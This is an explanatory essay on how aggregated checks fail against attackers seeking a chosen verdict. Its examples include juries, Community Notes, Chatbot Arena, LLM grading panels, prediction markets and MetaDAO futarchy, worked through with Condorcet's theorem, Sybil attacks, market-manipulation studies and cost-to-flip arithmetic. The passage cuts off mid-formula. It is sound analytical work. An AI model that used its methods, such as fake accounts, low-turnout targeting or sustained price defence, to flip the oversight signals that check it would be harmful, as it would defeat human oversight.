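# When votes, ratings and juries fail against an attacker who wants a particular verdict

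## How combined judgements are supposed to correct errors

An aggregated oversight signal is a decision or score that combines many separate judgements and serves as a check on a claim, a system or an institution. Elections and juries are the oldest examples. Online platforms, AI companies and cryptocurrency projects rely on newer ones, often because no single expert has the time to settle every case or is trusted by everyone to do so.

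Combined judgements come in several kinds. In a rater pool, paid or volunteer participants score a stream of items. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. Community fact-checks let a platform's users correct one another. In the Community Notes programme on X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. X displays a correction only if enough raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. In a panel, a few people or machines judge the same case. Examples include a court's jury and a group of three language models that each grade a chatbot's answer for a developer who takes the majority grade.

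Governance votes decide what an organisation does. Holders of UNI, a tradable digital token, vote on changes to the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, with one vote per token. Decision markets base the decision on prices instead of votes. MetaDAO, another cryptocurrency project, opens two markets in its own token for each proposal. Trades in the first market stand only if the proposal passes, and trades in the second stand only if it fails. MetaDAO adopts the proposal if traders price the token sufficiently higher in the first market.

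People who combine judgements commonly hope that individual errors will fall in different directions and cancel out. The statistician Francis Galton found an example at a cattle fair in 1906, where visitors had submitted written guesses of the slaughtering weight of an ox. The median guess (the middle one when all are ranked) was within 0.8% of the true weight and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), far more accurate than the individual guesses.

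### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a long essay on the probability that majority decisions are correct. Its best-known result, now called the Condorcet jury theorem, concerns questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of picking the correct answer, that probability is greater than one half, and each voter is right or wrong independently of the others, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

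Three voters who are each right 60% of the time are enough to see how this works. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two can be right in three different ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. The sum is 0.648, so three voters already do a little better than one. For *N* voters, of whom *m* make a majority, 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) points to the general formula, which adds up every way of getting at least *m* correct votes:

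$$P = \sum_{i=m}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{N-i}$$

The formula gives these chances of a correct majority:

| Independent voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 52.7% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 58.0% | 2.1% |

Each vote is like the toss of a coin weighted towards the truth. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the wrong side can easily win among a few voters, but as more vote, the share of correct votes settles close to 60%, well above half. The number of voters needed depends heavily on how often each is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority passes 80% reliability with 17 voters if each is right 60% of the time, but it needs 71 voters at 55%, 1,771 at 51% and 7,083 at 50.5%.

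Similar results exist for signals that are not yes-or-no votes. When there are several options and the most popular one wins, voters can be right less than half the time, as long as each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. When numerical estimates are averaged, the law of large numbers implies that the average approaches the true value as more estimates are added, provided that the estimates are independent and are, on average, neither too high nor too low. The second condition is hard to meet. If every rater gives half a point extra to answers that sound confident, the average of a thousand raters will be very close to half a point too high for those answers.

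### What the reassurance rests on

Taken to its limit, Condorcet's theorem describes a crowd that is never wrong, which is hard to believe of any real crowd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this conclusion untenable and suggests reading theorems that reach it as arguments against their own premises. The theorem also assumes a correct answer that exists before the vote and does not depend on it. That assumption is usually reasonable for a fact-check, but people can dispute it for a vote on which of two projects deserves a grant.

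Granting a correct answer, the reassurance needs five things to hold:

1. Each voter is right more often than a coin toss would be.
2. The voters' errors are independent.
3. Each participant is one person.
4. Enough honest people take part in this particular case.
5. Nobody votes for a reason unrelated to the truth.

Condorcet's theorem explicitly assumes that voters are competent and independent. Its set-up also assumes that a number of people each cast one vote and try to get the answer right. Condorcet saw some of the problems with this. Urken's *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai* lists questions that Condorcet raised in his introduction about applying the model: how members of an assembly influence each other's votes, how bad faith affects the outcome, and how to regard the practice of counting relatives' votes as one. A widely used English translation, which Keith Baker prepared for students,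 omits the 28 pages that contain these questions.

The right-hand column of the table shows what happens when the premise of competence fails. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority becomes less reliable as voters are added, and with 101 voters it is almost always wrong. A person's competence also varies with the kind of case. Someone may judge most criminal trials correctly and still be wrong more often than not in trials where a witness seems honest but is lying. A good average record is therefore weak evidence of how well someone will judge a case that has been prepared to mislead them. A larger group can also be less reliable than a smaller one if the new members are less able than the old ones. People in large anonymous bodies may also feel less responsible and put in less effort.

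A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but it does not make the votes independent. Voters who have read the same report, learned the same method or sat in the same overheated room can still make the same mistakes. These correlated errors will be common in a large group that gets its information from one source.

Participation is a simpler matter. The number that counts in the formula is the number of votes in the case at hand, and members who stay away add nothing to it. If a platform has a million members and eleven of them rate a given correction, the relevant row of the table is the one for eleven, even on the generous assumption that the eleven are a fair sample of the million. (They may well be the eleven who care most about how it comes out.)

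Conventional jury models assume that everyone wants the group to reach the correct decision, but even voters who want this may not vote for what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a member of a nine-person jury who believes the defendant is guilty but realizes that her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case, four competent colleagues believe the defendant is innocent, which makes innocence more likely than she had thought, so she votes to acquit. If all nine reasoned this way, they would acquit a defendant whom every one of them believed guilty. Probably few real voters think like this, partly because the chance of casting the deciding vote in a large group is so small that most people would rather say what they believe.

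A majority can find the correct outcome even when everyone votes out of self-interest, provided that "correct" means the outcome that serves most voters and each voter has a fair idea of what serves them. The damaging voter is one who supports the same outcome whatever the facts are. If the two answers are equally likely to be correct, that voter is right half the time and the vote carries no information. If votes are independent, the best voting rule would weight voters by their competence and give this one a weight of zero. A simple majority gives the vote full weight because nothing on the ballot sets it apart. A large membership does not protect against such voters, and a group that is large because anyone may join is more exposed to them.

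### Fake accounts

The premise that each participant is one person fails because a system can count accounts but usually cannot count people. Douceur explained why in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store data or do work for one another without a central operator. Such a network protects itself against a bad machine by giving the same job to several machines, which works only if the machines are actually separate.

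Douceur distinguishes an entity, the actual participant, from an identity, the name under which a participant appears to others. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities, and the system counts each as a separate participant. These identities are known as fake accounts, or Sybil accounts.

If no trusted authority confirms that each identity belongs to a different entity, the network must either test newcomers itself or rely on existing members to vouch for them. Douceur proves that both methods have limits.

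Two identities can show directly that they are distinct only by doing together what one entity could not do alone, so a test of distinctness has to demand substantial resources, such as the computing power to solve a puzzle. But the weakest legitimate participant must be able to pass, so an attacker with a hundred times that participant's resources can pass as a hundred identities. If the network tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same resources for each test and create any number of identities. Vouching has a similar weakness. If a newcomer needs, say, five existing members as sponsors, an attacker who already has five identities in the network can use them to sponsor any number of others.

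If a system can withstand a fraction φ of its identities being hostile, and each hostile entity runs *g* identities, then according to Douceur it can withstand only a fraction φ/*g* of its entities being hostile. For example, a vote that is safe with 5% hostile accounts is safe with only about 0.5% hostile people if each of them runs ten accounts.

Douceur concludes that the conditions for doing without an authority are unrealistic in any large network: nearly equal resources for all, simultaneous tests coordinated across the whole system, and a required number of sponsors larger than the number of bad participants. This result applies to strangers who know each other only through messages. A court that summons jurors by name has the authority that the model leaves out, as does a company that checks its raters' passports, and the protection then depends on how reliable that authority is.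 Some networks of the time identified machines by their internet addresses, and so relied, perhaps without their designers noticing, on the body that allocates those addresses. Douceur pointed out that a proposed privacy feature of the address system would largely have removed that protection.

Token votes count tokens, not people, so an actor gains nothing by spreading the same tokens over a thousand accounts. Their weakness is that anyone with enough money can buy more tokens.

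### Noise, shared bias and attack

Random noise is error with no common direction, as when one rater misreads the question, another is tired, and a third clicks the wrong button. Condorcet's theorem applies to this kind of error, and more voters do correct it. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the chance of a wrong majority falls from about 25% with 11 voters to about 2% with 101.

Shared bias pushes many voters the same way in the same case, without anyone intending it. Suppose the evidence is clear in three quarters of cases, and each voter is right 70% of the time in those. In the remaining quarter the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right 30% of the time. Each voter is therefore right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote is right about 71% of the time with 11 voters, about 75% with 101, and still 75% with a million, because a large group gets nearly all the clear cases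 right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result that a very large group performs only as well as its evidence allows.

In a deliberate attack, someone chooses both the direction of the error and the case in which it occurs. Suppose one attacker adds 20 fake accounts, all voting for the wrong answer, to the earlier example of 101 honest voters whose majority is right 98% of the time. The chance of a correct result drops to about one half, and with 40 fake accounts it drops to about 2%. Adding honest voters helps here, as it would not against a shared bias, but getting back to 98% against 40 fake accounts takes about 400 honest voters, some 300 more than before. An attacker can also tamper with the evidence instead of the voting, for instance by planting a convincing forgery. The votes are then all honest, and from the outside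 the attack looks like an ordinary shared bias.

A signal's track record is a weak guide to its security. Accuracy on a sample of past cases gives a fair estimate of noise and will reveal some shared biases. It reveals very little about the risk from a verdict-seeking attacker, an actor who values a particular outcome for its own sake and accepts a loss inside the mechanism to get it. Such an actor has no reason to interfere with the ordinary cases that make up the record.

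## Why an attacker who accepts losses is different: the evidence from markets

An attacker who wants a particular verdict is easiest to study in a prediction market, because anyone who wants to distort the result there has to pay for it trade by trade. Traders buy and sell contracts that typically pay $1 if a future event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% will therefore buy at 40 cents and sell at 60, and outsiders commonly read a price of 50 cents as a 50% chance.

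A profit-seeking attacker distorts the result only if the mechanism, or a bet on it, pays more than the distortion costs. Suppose the evidence supports 50%, and such an attacker keeps buying contracts until the price reaches 60 cents. The attacker hopes to make money from other people's reactions, perhaps by setting off a rush of buyers and selling to them at 65 cents. If no rush comes, the attacker holds contracts that cost up to 60 cents each and are worth 50, and has no reason to try again.

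An attacker who wants a particular verdict can benefit from influencing the market price even while losing money on the trades. The commentator Matt Yglesias suggested that coal and oil interests might happily lose money in a market on climate change if misleading prices there weakened support for clean-energy laws. The economist Robin Hanson responded to this example in his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*. Politicians have often bet on themselves in the hope of looking more electable (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*). A contractor who loses $400,000 in a market and thereby wins a $1 million payment is also a verdict-seeking attacker, because the gain comes from the verdict rather than the trading.

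### The case that manipulation corrects itself

Hanson answered that rich manipulators would be good for climate markets. If a manipulator keeps a contract's price at 60 cents when it is worth 50, anyone who sells at that price gains 10 cents on average. People who already know the right price will sell. Others now have a reason to work it out, since research that earned nothing while the price was correct can earn 10 cents a contract. Their selling pushes the price back down, and if the manipulator keeps buying, they can make more money. Traders who expect manipulators will do some of this research in advance.

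Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, formalized the argument in a variant of the economist Albert Kyle's model of financial markets. An informed trader, who knows something about an asset's value, trades alongside noise traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees only the sum of all the orders and sets the price at the best estimate of the asset's value given that sum. Hanson and Oprea added a manipulator who has a target price and whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the price's distance from it.

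If the other traders do not know the manipulator's target price, the average target has no effect on prices. When manipulators usually want the price higher, for example, the market maker expects the push and subtracts it. The unpredictable part of the push remains and acts as extra noise. Hanson and Oprea show that more of this noise can make prices more accurate on average, because it makes informed trading more profitable and so gives more people a reason to become informed.

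The simplest version of Kyle's model, with one informed trader, shows where the improvement has to come from. That trader's expected profit is

$$\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma_v\,\sigma_u$$

where *σ*ᵥ measures how uncertain everyone else is about the asset's value and *σ*ᵤ measures the amount of noise. Twice the noise means twice the profit. It does not change the accuracy of the price, because the informed trader simply trades twice as much under cover of the larger noise. Prices become more accurate only if the higher profit leads somebody to find out more than they would have otherwise.

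Hanson's post argues that manipulators improve prices only on average, across everything manipulators might want and everything traders might know. In a single case, with everyone else's behaviour fixed, a manipulator who buys still raises the price, provided that others think the buyer might know something and cannot see how badly the buyer wants a high price. If traders ignored every large unexplained purchase, they would also ignore the insiders whose knowledge makes the price informative. The average may be what matters for a forecaster with a hundred questions, but not for a check on an institution, because prices can be better on average and still wrong on the one question that a verdict-seeking attacker cares about. Hanson says his argument supports a reasonable presumption, not an absolute guarantee.

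In practice the presumption has three premises:

1. Other traders know that manipulation is likely. Otherwise they may take the attacker's purchases for news and follow them.
2. They have enough money to keep selling for as long as the attacker keeps buying.
3. They can tell what the right price is, or can find out for less than the correction will earn them.

The contract must also pay out according to what actually happened, and it may not do so if token holders vote to settle disputes about the outcome.

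### Laboratory tests

In 2006 Hanson, Oprea and David Porter published an experiment in which the first premise held almost perfectly. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) describe its design in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. Volunteers traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them learned one amount it would not pay and half learned the other, so the group had enough information to work out the answer but no single trader did. In some sessions, a number of traders earned extra money based on the median price, so they had a reason to push prices up. The other traders knew the direction of this manipulation and allowed for it, which made it ineffective.

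In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who watched the trading and guessed each asset's value. Each asset was worth either 0 or 100. Each trader got a hint that was right two times in three, but the observers got none. Some traders had a common target value and earned a bonus that rose with the share of observers who guessed it. These traders tried to move prices, but the observers guessed as accurately as they did in markets without them.

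Deck and colleagues saw two weaknesses in these tests. The manipulators paid for their own trading losses, so they had to weigh manipulation against ordinary profit. Several of them also shared a goal, so each would have preferred to leave the expensive buying to the others. Deck and colleagues therefore designed an experiment to favour the manipulator.

Eight traders, each with 300 units of experimental money, traded shares worth 100 if a hidden event was "Black" and 0 if it was "White". Each again had a hint that was right two times in three. If *n* of the eight hints pointed to Black, someone who saw all of them would value a share at

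$$100 \times \frac{2^{n}}{2^{n}+2^{8-n}}$$

which is 80 for five hints and about 94 for six. This is the price the market would reach if trading combined all the information. Forecasters, who had no hints, watched the trading and divided 100 units between Black and White according to their confidence.

The manipulator knew the true event and held 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator's pay depended only on the forecasters' mistakes, not on trading profits or losses. It was $6.25 for a round in which the forecasters put half their money on the wrong event, and $12.50 if they put all of it there. Deck and colleagues chose four of the higher-earning traders from earlier sessions to take turns in the role. Everyone knew that a manipulator might be active, but not in which rounds.

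Without manipulators, average prices followed the combined information fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69 over 20 rounds. In a second session with more cash and still no manipulators, the correlation was 0.59, so extra money alone did little harm. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02. The forecasters' decisions were no longer reliably related to the combined information, and forecasters without earlier experience did worse than chance. They tended to put more on White when the truth was Black and vice versa, and their decisions had a correlation of −0.51 with the true event.

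The manipulators also made trading profits in almost 70% of the rounds in which they were active, while ordinary traders lost 9% of their money on average. This contradicts the first step of the reassuring argument, that the manipulator loses money to whoever trades on the other side. The likely reason is that the third premise failed, because each trader had only one weak hint while the manipulator knew the answer. Someone who submits a dishonest proposal or a forged document to a panel of judges also often knows more than the judges.

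Unaccepted bids and offers still contained some information. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the bids and offers, and the most successful forecasters watched the balance between bids and offers and ignored prices. Deck and colleagues reasonably ask whether a manipulator who knew this would fake bids and offers too. Their evidence is thin, with one session for each set-up and only 16 manipulated rounds. It shows that a market can fail in this way but gives little idea of how often one would.

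### Small pushes in 817 real markets

Studies outside the laboratory had mostly been reassuring. Historical attacks on election markets moved prices for a while, but prices then returned close to their earlier levels. However, these studies couldn't observe what prices would have done without the attacks. Rasooly and Rozzi addressed this with a randomized experiment on Manifold, a prediction site with about 10,000 active users. It covered 817 yes-or-no markets on subjects such as elections, wars, sport and progress in AI. In each market, they either bought "yes" until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" until it fell by 5, or did nothing, with equal probability. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

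Manifold's users traded in a currency called Mana, which they could not cash out but could donate to charity at 100 Mana to the dollar. The site nevertheless had a good record. Events priced at 40%, for example, had happened about 40% of the time. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets with fewer than ten traders and markets where moving the price would have cost more than 200 Mana, so no single manipulation cost more than $2.

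Immediately after the trades, prices in the "yes" group had risen about 10 points relative to those in the "no" group. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week and 6.9 after 30 days. After 60 days it was still 5.6 points, or 5.9 in the markets whose questions remained open. Other traders undid a quarter of the push in the first week and only another 6% of it over the next three.

They undid more in some kinds of market than in others. The last column gives the probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance if the two groups were really alike.

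| Markets compared | Push undone after a week, first group | Push undone after a week, second group | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many traders / few traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| Outside forecast / none | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| Some trading in the past day / none | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| High total trading volume / low | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |
| Many comments / few comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |

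The outside forecast came from Metaculus, another forecasting site that had some of the same questions. All five differences are in the direction expected from the three premises, but only one is significant at the 5% level, and Rasooly and Rozzi could not assign traders or outside forecasts to markets at random. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 56 on average, people undid only 37% of the push in a week.

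Rasooly and Rozzi's own model helps to explain why correction stops halfway. Traders in it dislike risk, have limited money and disagree about the question to begin with. Each one responds to a price that looks too high by betting somewhat more against it, and stops when the possible loss outweighs the expected gain. In a simulated market with 11 such traders, a push from 50% to 55% faded by only about 40%. Traders may also revise their beliefs towards the price. If a trader's original belief is *π* and the price is *p*, the revised belief is

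$$\pi' = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)\pi$$

where *λ* runs from 0, for someone who ignores the price, to 1, for someone who believes it completely. When everyone has *λ* = 1, the push never fades. An outside forecast plausibly lowers *λ*, because it gives traders another place to look.

The simulation also shows that a distortion can cost little when nobody trades against it. On Manifold, a program sells shares from its own reserves and raises the price with every purchase. Under the model's pricing rule, moving the simulated market from 50% to 55% takes about 106 units of money and buys about 201 shares. If the true chance is 50%, those shares are worth about 100.5 units, so the attacker risks the full 106 but expects to lose only about 5.

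Using real money did not obviously change the result. When Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that users could cash out at close to a dollar per unit, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of them, pushing prices by 4 points with trades that cost $15.72 on average. The gap shrank from 8 points, perhaps faster than before, but remained on each of the six days for which they had complete data.

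The people who pushed these prices did so only once, by a small amount, in markets where nobody had a reason to expect it, and then left. The experiment therefore measures how much prices correct when the first premise fails, but does not show whether an attacker could hold a price up while others sell. Rasooly and Rozzi think it somewhat understates the danger, since a real manipulator could trade repeatedly and vary the amounts. They also think a very large push might fail because nobody would believe the new price.

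### What it costs to hold a price

An attacker who wants a verdict usually has to keep the price where it is until the decision, and that means buying from everyone who wants to sell at that price. Let *g* be the gap between the price the attacker defends and what each unit is really worth, and let *Q* be the number of units that others sell into the attacker's bids. Those sales are the corrective participation, the trades by honest participants that push a distorted result back. The attacker loses *g* on each unit. If the verdict is privately worth *B*, the attack pays as long as

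$$B > g \times Q$$

The product on the right is the cost to flip, the least an attacker must spend to change this verdict. A profit-seeking attacker with no stake in the verdict has a *B* of zero, so any corrective selling makes the defence lose money.

The inequality matters most in futarchy, Hanson's proposal to use market prices to make decisions. MetaDAO, for example, runs a pass market and a fail market for each proposal. Suppose such an organisation adopts a proposal only if the pass price is at least 2% above the fail price, and a consultant asks for $1 million from the treasury for work that nobody needs. The token is worth $1.00 if the proposal fails and $0.98 if it passes, so the consultant has to hold the pass price at $1.02, which is $0.04 more than the token would be worth if the proposal passed.

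If other traders sell 10 million tokens at that price, the defence costs $400,000 and the consultant comes out $600,000 ahead. The consultant breaks even at 25 million tokens. Buying the 10 million tokens also requires $10.2 million in cash, although the tokens are worth nearly that much. A shortage of cash may therefore stop an attacker who would accept the loss.

Twenty-five million is a great deal of selling. If the $1 million payment is the only damage, a fall of 2% implies that there are 50 million tokens in all, so holders would have to sell half of them. More generally, if a proposal transfers a fraction *d* of the token's value to the attacker and the hurdle is *h*, the attack stops paying only when others sell a fraction

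$$\frac{Q}{N} = \frac{d}{d+h}$$

of all *N* tokens. With no hurdle this is 100%, for the simple reason that a thief who has not yet bought every token is still stealing partly from someone else. Larger thefts require more selling, but they also offer each seller more, so an obvious attempt to empty the treasury should attract far more sellers than a mildly wasteful contract.

Holders may not want to sell in the pass market, because they would give up the token if the proposal passes. Someone who thinks the contract is a small waste may still want to own the token at $1.02. Traders who do not own the token can help if the market lets them bet against the token. But whoever sells, the sale takes effect only if the proposal passes. A contributor to *Votes as buy orders*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, concluded from this that nobody has a reason to commit money against a proposal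 that looks almost certain to fail, and that some such proposals must therefore succeed.

An attacker can also change the terms of the inequality instead of paying, for example by making the proposal vague, which reduces *Q*. Suppose a sceptic could sell a million tokens at $1.02. The sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that the proposal is bad and the token will be worth $0.994, in which case selling gains $26,000. The sceptic also sees a 40% chance that the undisclosed details are excellent and the token will be worth $1.08, in which case selling loses $60,000. Selling would lose $8,400 on average, so the sceptic doesn't sell, despite believing that the proposal is probably bad.

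A threat can remove *g*. A supplier who demands $500,000 for a service worth $100,000 might bring the pass price down to $0.99. If the supplier also threatens to do damage should the proposal fail, and the fail price drops from $1.00 to $0.965, the proposal needs a pass price of only about $0.984 and passes without any manipulative trading. Both prices are correct, since paying is better than suffering the damage. The organisation would do better to refuse all such threats, but its rule requires it to compare the two prices, so it has to rely on reviewers to screen proposals beforehand.

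A contractor can also limit its loss by doing the promised work only if defending the price would cost more than the work. For example, a contractor might be paid $300,000 for work that costs $180,000, with the defended price $0.03 per token above the fair price if the work isn't done. If traders sell 4 million tokens, the defence costs $120,000, so the contractor takes the payment and the organisation gets nothing. If they sell 10 million, the defence would cost $300,000, so the contractor does the work, which makes the defended price fair and removes the loss.

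### Two failed raids

The best-known counterexample comes from MetaDAO itself. The project's founder, who goes by Proph3t, describes it in *Revolutionizing Governance*, an interview on the podcast Behind The Screen with Gramajo. Ben Hawkins of the Solana Foundation proposed to buy META, MetaDAO's token, from the project for less than the market price. He then spent $250,000 bidding up the token in the pass market. Other traders saw that they could sell to him at the inflated price and, if the proposal passed, buy back later for less. They kept selling, the average pass price did not stay above the fail price, and the proposal failed.

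"Spent" is a little misleading, because Hawkins got the money back when the proposal failed and these trades were cancelled. Hawkins had staked $250,000 and would have taken the trading loss only if the proposal had passed. Failed attempts are therefore cheap enough that an attacker can afford to make several.

The prize was also small. According to Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, which summarizes another interview with Proph3t, Hawkins wanted $50,000 worth of META and bid as though passage would double the token's value. Even if the proposal had offered the tokens at half price, he would have gained at most about $50,000. A buyer who pays twice the fair price loses half of what he spends, so $100,000 of filled bids would have cancelled that gain. On these rough figures, Hawkins stood to lose more than he could gain from early on, and the episode is weak evidence about an attacker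 with a larger prize and a smaller price gap to defend.

Another offer from Hawkins, in February 2024, shows a way to remove the motive to bid up the pass market. *Proposal 8*, by Hawkins and 0xNallok, set out a purchase of up to 500 META for $100,000, at the average price in the pass market or $200, whichever was higher. Anyone who bid up the pass market would therefore also have raised the price Hawkins had to pay. This pricing rule works for a sale of tokens but has no obvious counterpart for a payment to a contractor.

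Blockworks Research's *The Market Said No* describes a harder test. On July 31, 2026, someone proposed transferring $1.57 million, practically the whole treasury of the privacy project Umbra, to their own wallet. Umbra decides on proposals by average prices over time in MetaDAO's markets, so a brief spike is not enough. The attacker bought in the pass market in small steps, then sold $103,600 worth of tokens in the fail market, which drove the fail price down to $0.26. Traders bought the cheap tokens there and sold the expensive ones in the pass market. After one sale of $86,000 and 67 more trades within eight minutes, the pass price was again below the fail price, and the attacker soon gave up. The proposal failed with the pass price 17% below the fail price.

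All three premises held for Umbra. Anyone who read the proposal could see that it was theft and which price was too high, and enough traders had money at hand. The attack on the fail market probably also helped them, because purchases there stand when a proposal fails, so traders could profit from defeating the theft and not only from its success. The traders won, but the attacker stopped after using about $135,000, far less than the $1.57 million prize would have justified. Nobody knows how the traders would have fared against an attacker willing to lose $1 million.

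### Correction without a reward

The traders who defended Umbra did not need to care about the project. Blockworks Research contrasts this with a raid about a month earlier on another project, BonkDAO, which was decided by a vote. The attacker bought about $4.4 million of tokens, enough to meet the quorum (the minimum participation required for a vote to count), approved their own proposal while few others voted, and left with an estimated $20 million. Other holders could have voted against the proposal, but they would not have been paid for doing so.

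Suppose someone owns 0.01% of an organisation's tokens, and an attacker proposes to take $1 million. The holder stands to lose $100. Voting against the proposal saves that $100 only if the vote changes the result. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, the vote is worth 10 cents, which isn't enough to justify the trouble of reading the proposal. In the futarchy example, someone who sells 1,000 tokens across the $0.04 gap gains $40 if the proposal passes, whether or not the sale could have changed the result.

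A trader also earns more per unit by opposing an attacker who pushes a price further from the truth. In a vote, the reward for opposing shrinks as the attack grows, because adding another thousand votes to an already safe lead makes each honest vote less likely to matter. Volunteers who rate fact-checks, or raters who compare two chatbot answers, usually don't have even the $100 at stake. They take part out of interest, habit or a sense of duty, so an attacker who picks an obscure case may meet very little opposition.

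## How many votes change a result when few people take part

To change the result of a vote, an attacker has to overcome the margin, the number of votes by which the honest result leads. Suppose *n* honest members vote in a case and each is right with probability *p*. On average, *np* of them support the correct result and *n*(1 − *p*) oppose it, so the expected margin is

$$np - n(1-p) = n(2p-1)$$

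As in Condorcet's formula, the expected margin depends on the number of votes cast in the case, not the size of the membership. It equals that number times 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance that each voter is right, so it shrinks quickly as questions get harder. A hundred voters have an expected margin of 20 votes if each is right 60% of the time, 10 at 55% and 2 at 51%.

Each new hostile vote, such as one from a fake account, reduces the margin by one. Getting an honest voter to switch sides reduces it by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. Overturning a margin of 20 therefore takes 21 new votes or 11 switched ones.

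### An example with 10,000 members

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 members, of whom 200 work for an attacker and always vote as the attacker wants. The other 9,800 are honest, and each is right 60% of the time. If 1% of the honest members vote, they cast 98 votes. Without the attacker, their majority would be right about 97% of the time, so the organisation's record in ordinary cases would look excellent.

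On average, those 98 votes favor the correct result by 98 × 0.2, or about 20 votes. The attacker adds 200 votes for the wrong result, so the correct result gets an average of 59 votes and the wrong one gets 239. The attacker would win even if all 98 honest voters were right.

With *a* hostile votes, the honest side leads on average only if

$$n > \frac{a}{2p-1}$$

In this example, more than 200 / 0.2 = 1,000 honest voters must take part, or about 10.2% of the 9,800. At exactly that turnout, each side has a roughly even chance of winning, so protecting the result requires somewhat more voters.

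| Turnout among honest members | Honest votes | Expected margin without the attack | Chance that the correct result wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 20 | 0% |
| 5% | 490 | 98 | close to 0% |
| 9% | 882 | 176 | 20% |
| 10.2% | 1,000 | 200 | 49% |
| 12% | 1,176 | 235 | 85% |
| 14% | 1,372 | 274 | 98% |

Each hostile vote in this example offsets five honest voters on average, since 1 / 0.2 = 5. On a harder question, where honest members are right only 51% of the time, it offsets 50. The honest side would then need 10,000 voters to match the attacker but has only 9,800, so the attacker would be ahead on average even if everyone voted.

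Average turnout is also a poor guide to safety, because the attacker chooses which case to target. Turnout among members might average 2% across 20 cases but reach 20% in one famous case and about 1% in each of the others. An attacker with the same 200 votes would lose the famous case but win any of the other 19.

### Close votes and the square root

The number of hostile votes needed to change a result grows with the number of voters, at a rate that depends on how evenly opinion splits. If every voter is equally likely to go either way, one side will nearly always lead by chance, typically by about the square root of the number of voters. That is around 100 votes among 10,000 voters and around 1,000, or only 0.1%, among a million. If each voter instead has a 60% chance of supporting the correct result, the lead is about a fifth of the total, or 2,000 votes among 10,000 and 200,000 among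 a million.

*Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (Xia and Conitzer, 2008) proves a much more general version for the evenly split case. The theorem covers rules under which each ballot adds points to a set of running totals and only the order of those totals determines the winner, as is true of nearly every commonly studied voting rule. When all possible ballots are equally likely, a coalition's chance of being able to change the result approaches zero if its size grows as a lower power of the number of voters than the square root, and the coalition is almost certain to be able to change the result if its size grows faster than the square root.

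*A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) shows that among *n* voters, a coalition of *c*√*n* members has a chance of being able to change the result that rises smoothly from zero to one as *c* grows. In a yes-or-no vote among 10,000 people who each independently have an equal chance of choosing either side, 50 extra votes can reverse the result about 38% of the time, 100 about 68% of the time and 200 about 95% of the time.

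*How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?* (Xia, 2012) gives a theorem that applies to electorates that lean one way. If voters choose their ballots independently and with the same probabilities, then in a large election with *n* voters, the number of votes an attacker must add, remove or change is almost always zero, proportional to √*n*, or proportional to *n*, or else no number is enough. Xia points out that the theorem describes what happens as electorates grow without limit. It does not give the size at which this pattern appears, or which of the four outcomes is most common.

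Small votes can behave like evenly split ones even when opinion leans. The expected margin *n*(2*p* − 1) is larger than the chance variation √*n* only if

$$n > \frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}$$

which takes 25 voters at 60% accuracy but 2,500 at 51%. An attacker who makes a case confusing enough to bring *p* down to one half therefore needs very few votes. Against 98 honest voters who are in effect guessing, 20 hostile votes win about 97% of the time.

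### Why honest members stay away

Suppose a proposal would pay an attacker $100,000 at a cost of $10 to each of the 10,000 members, and that reading it takes half an hour, which the typical member values at $10. If 1,000 members read it and vote it down, they spend $10,000 worth of time and save the organisation $100,000. But no member gains enough from a single vote to justify the reading, whereas all the hostile votes benefit the attacker, who would collect the whole $100,000.

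The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When everyone enjoys a benefit whether or not they helped to pay for it, large groups tend to provide too little of it, while small groups with a lot at stake per member organise more easily. In the 1980s the political scientists Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal applied this kind of reasoning to elections. In their model, a person votes if

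$$q \times B > c$$

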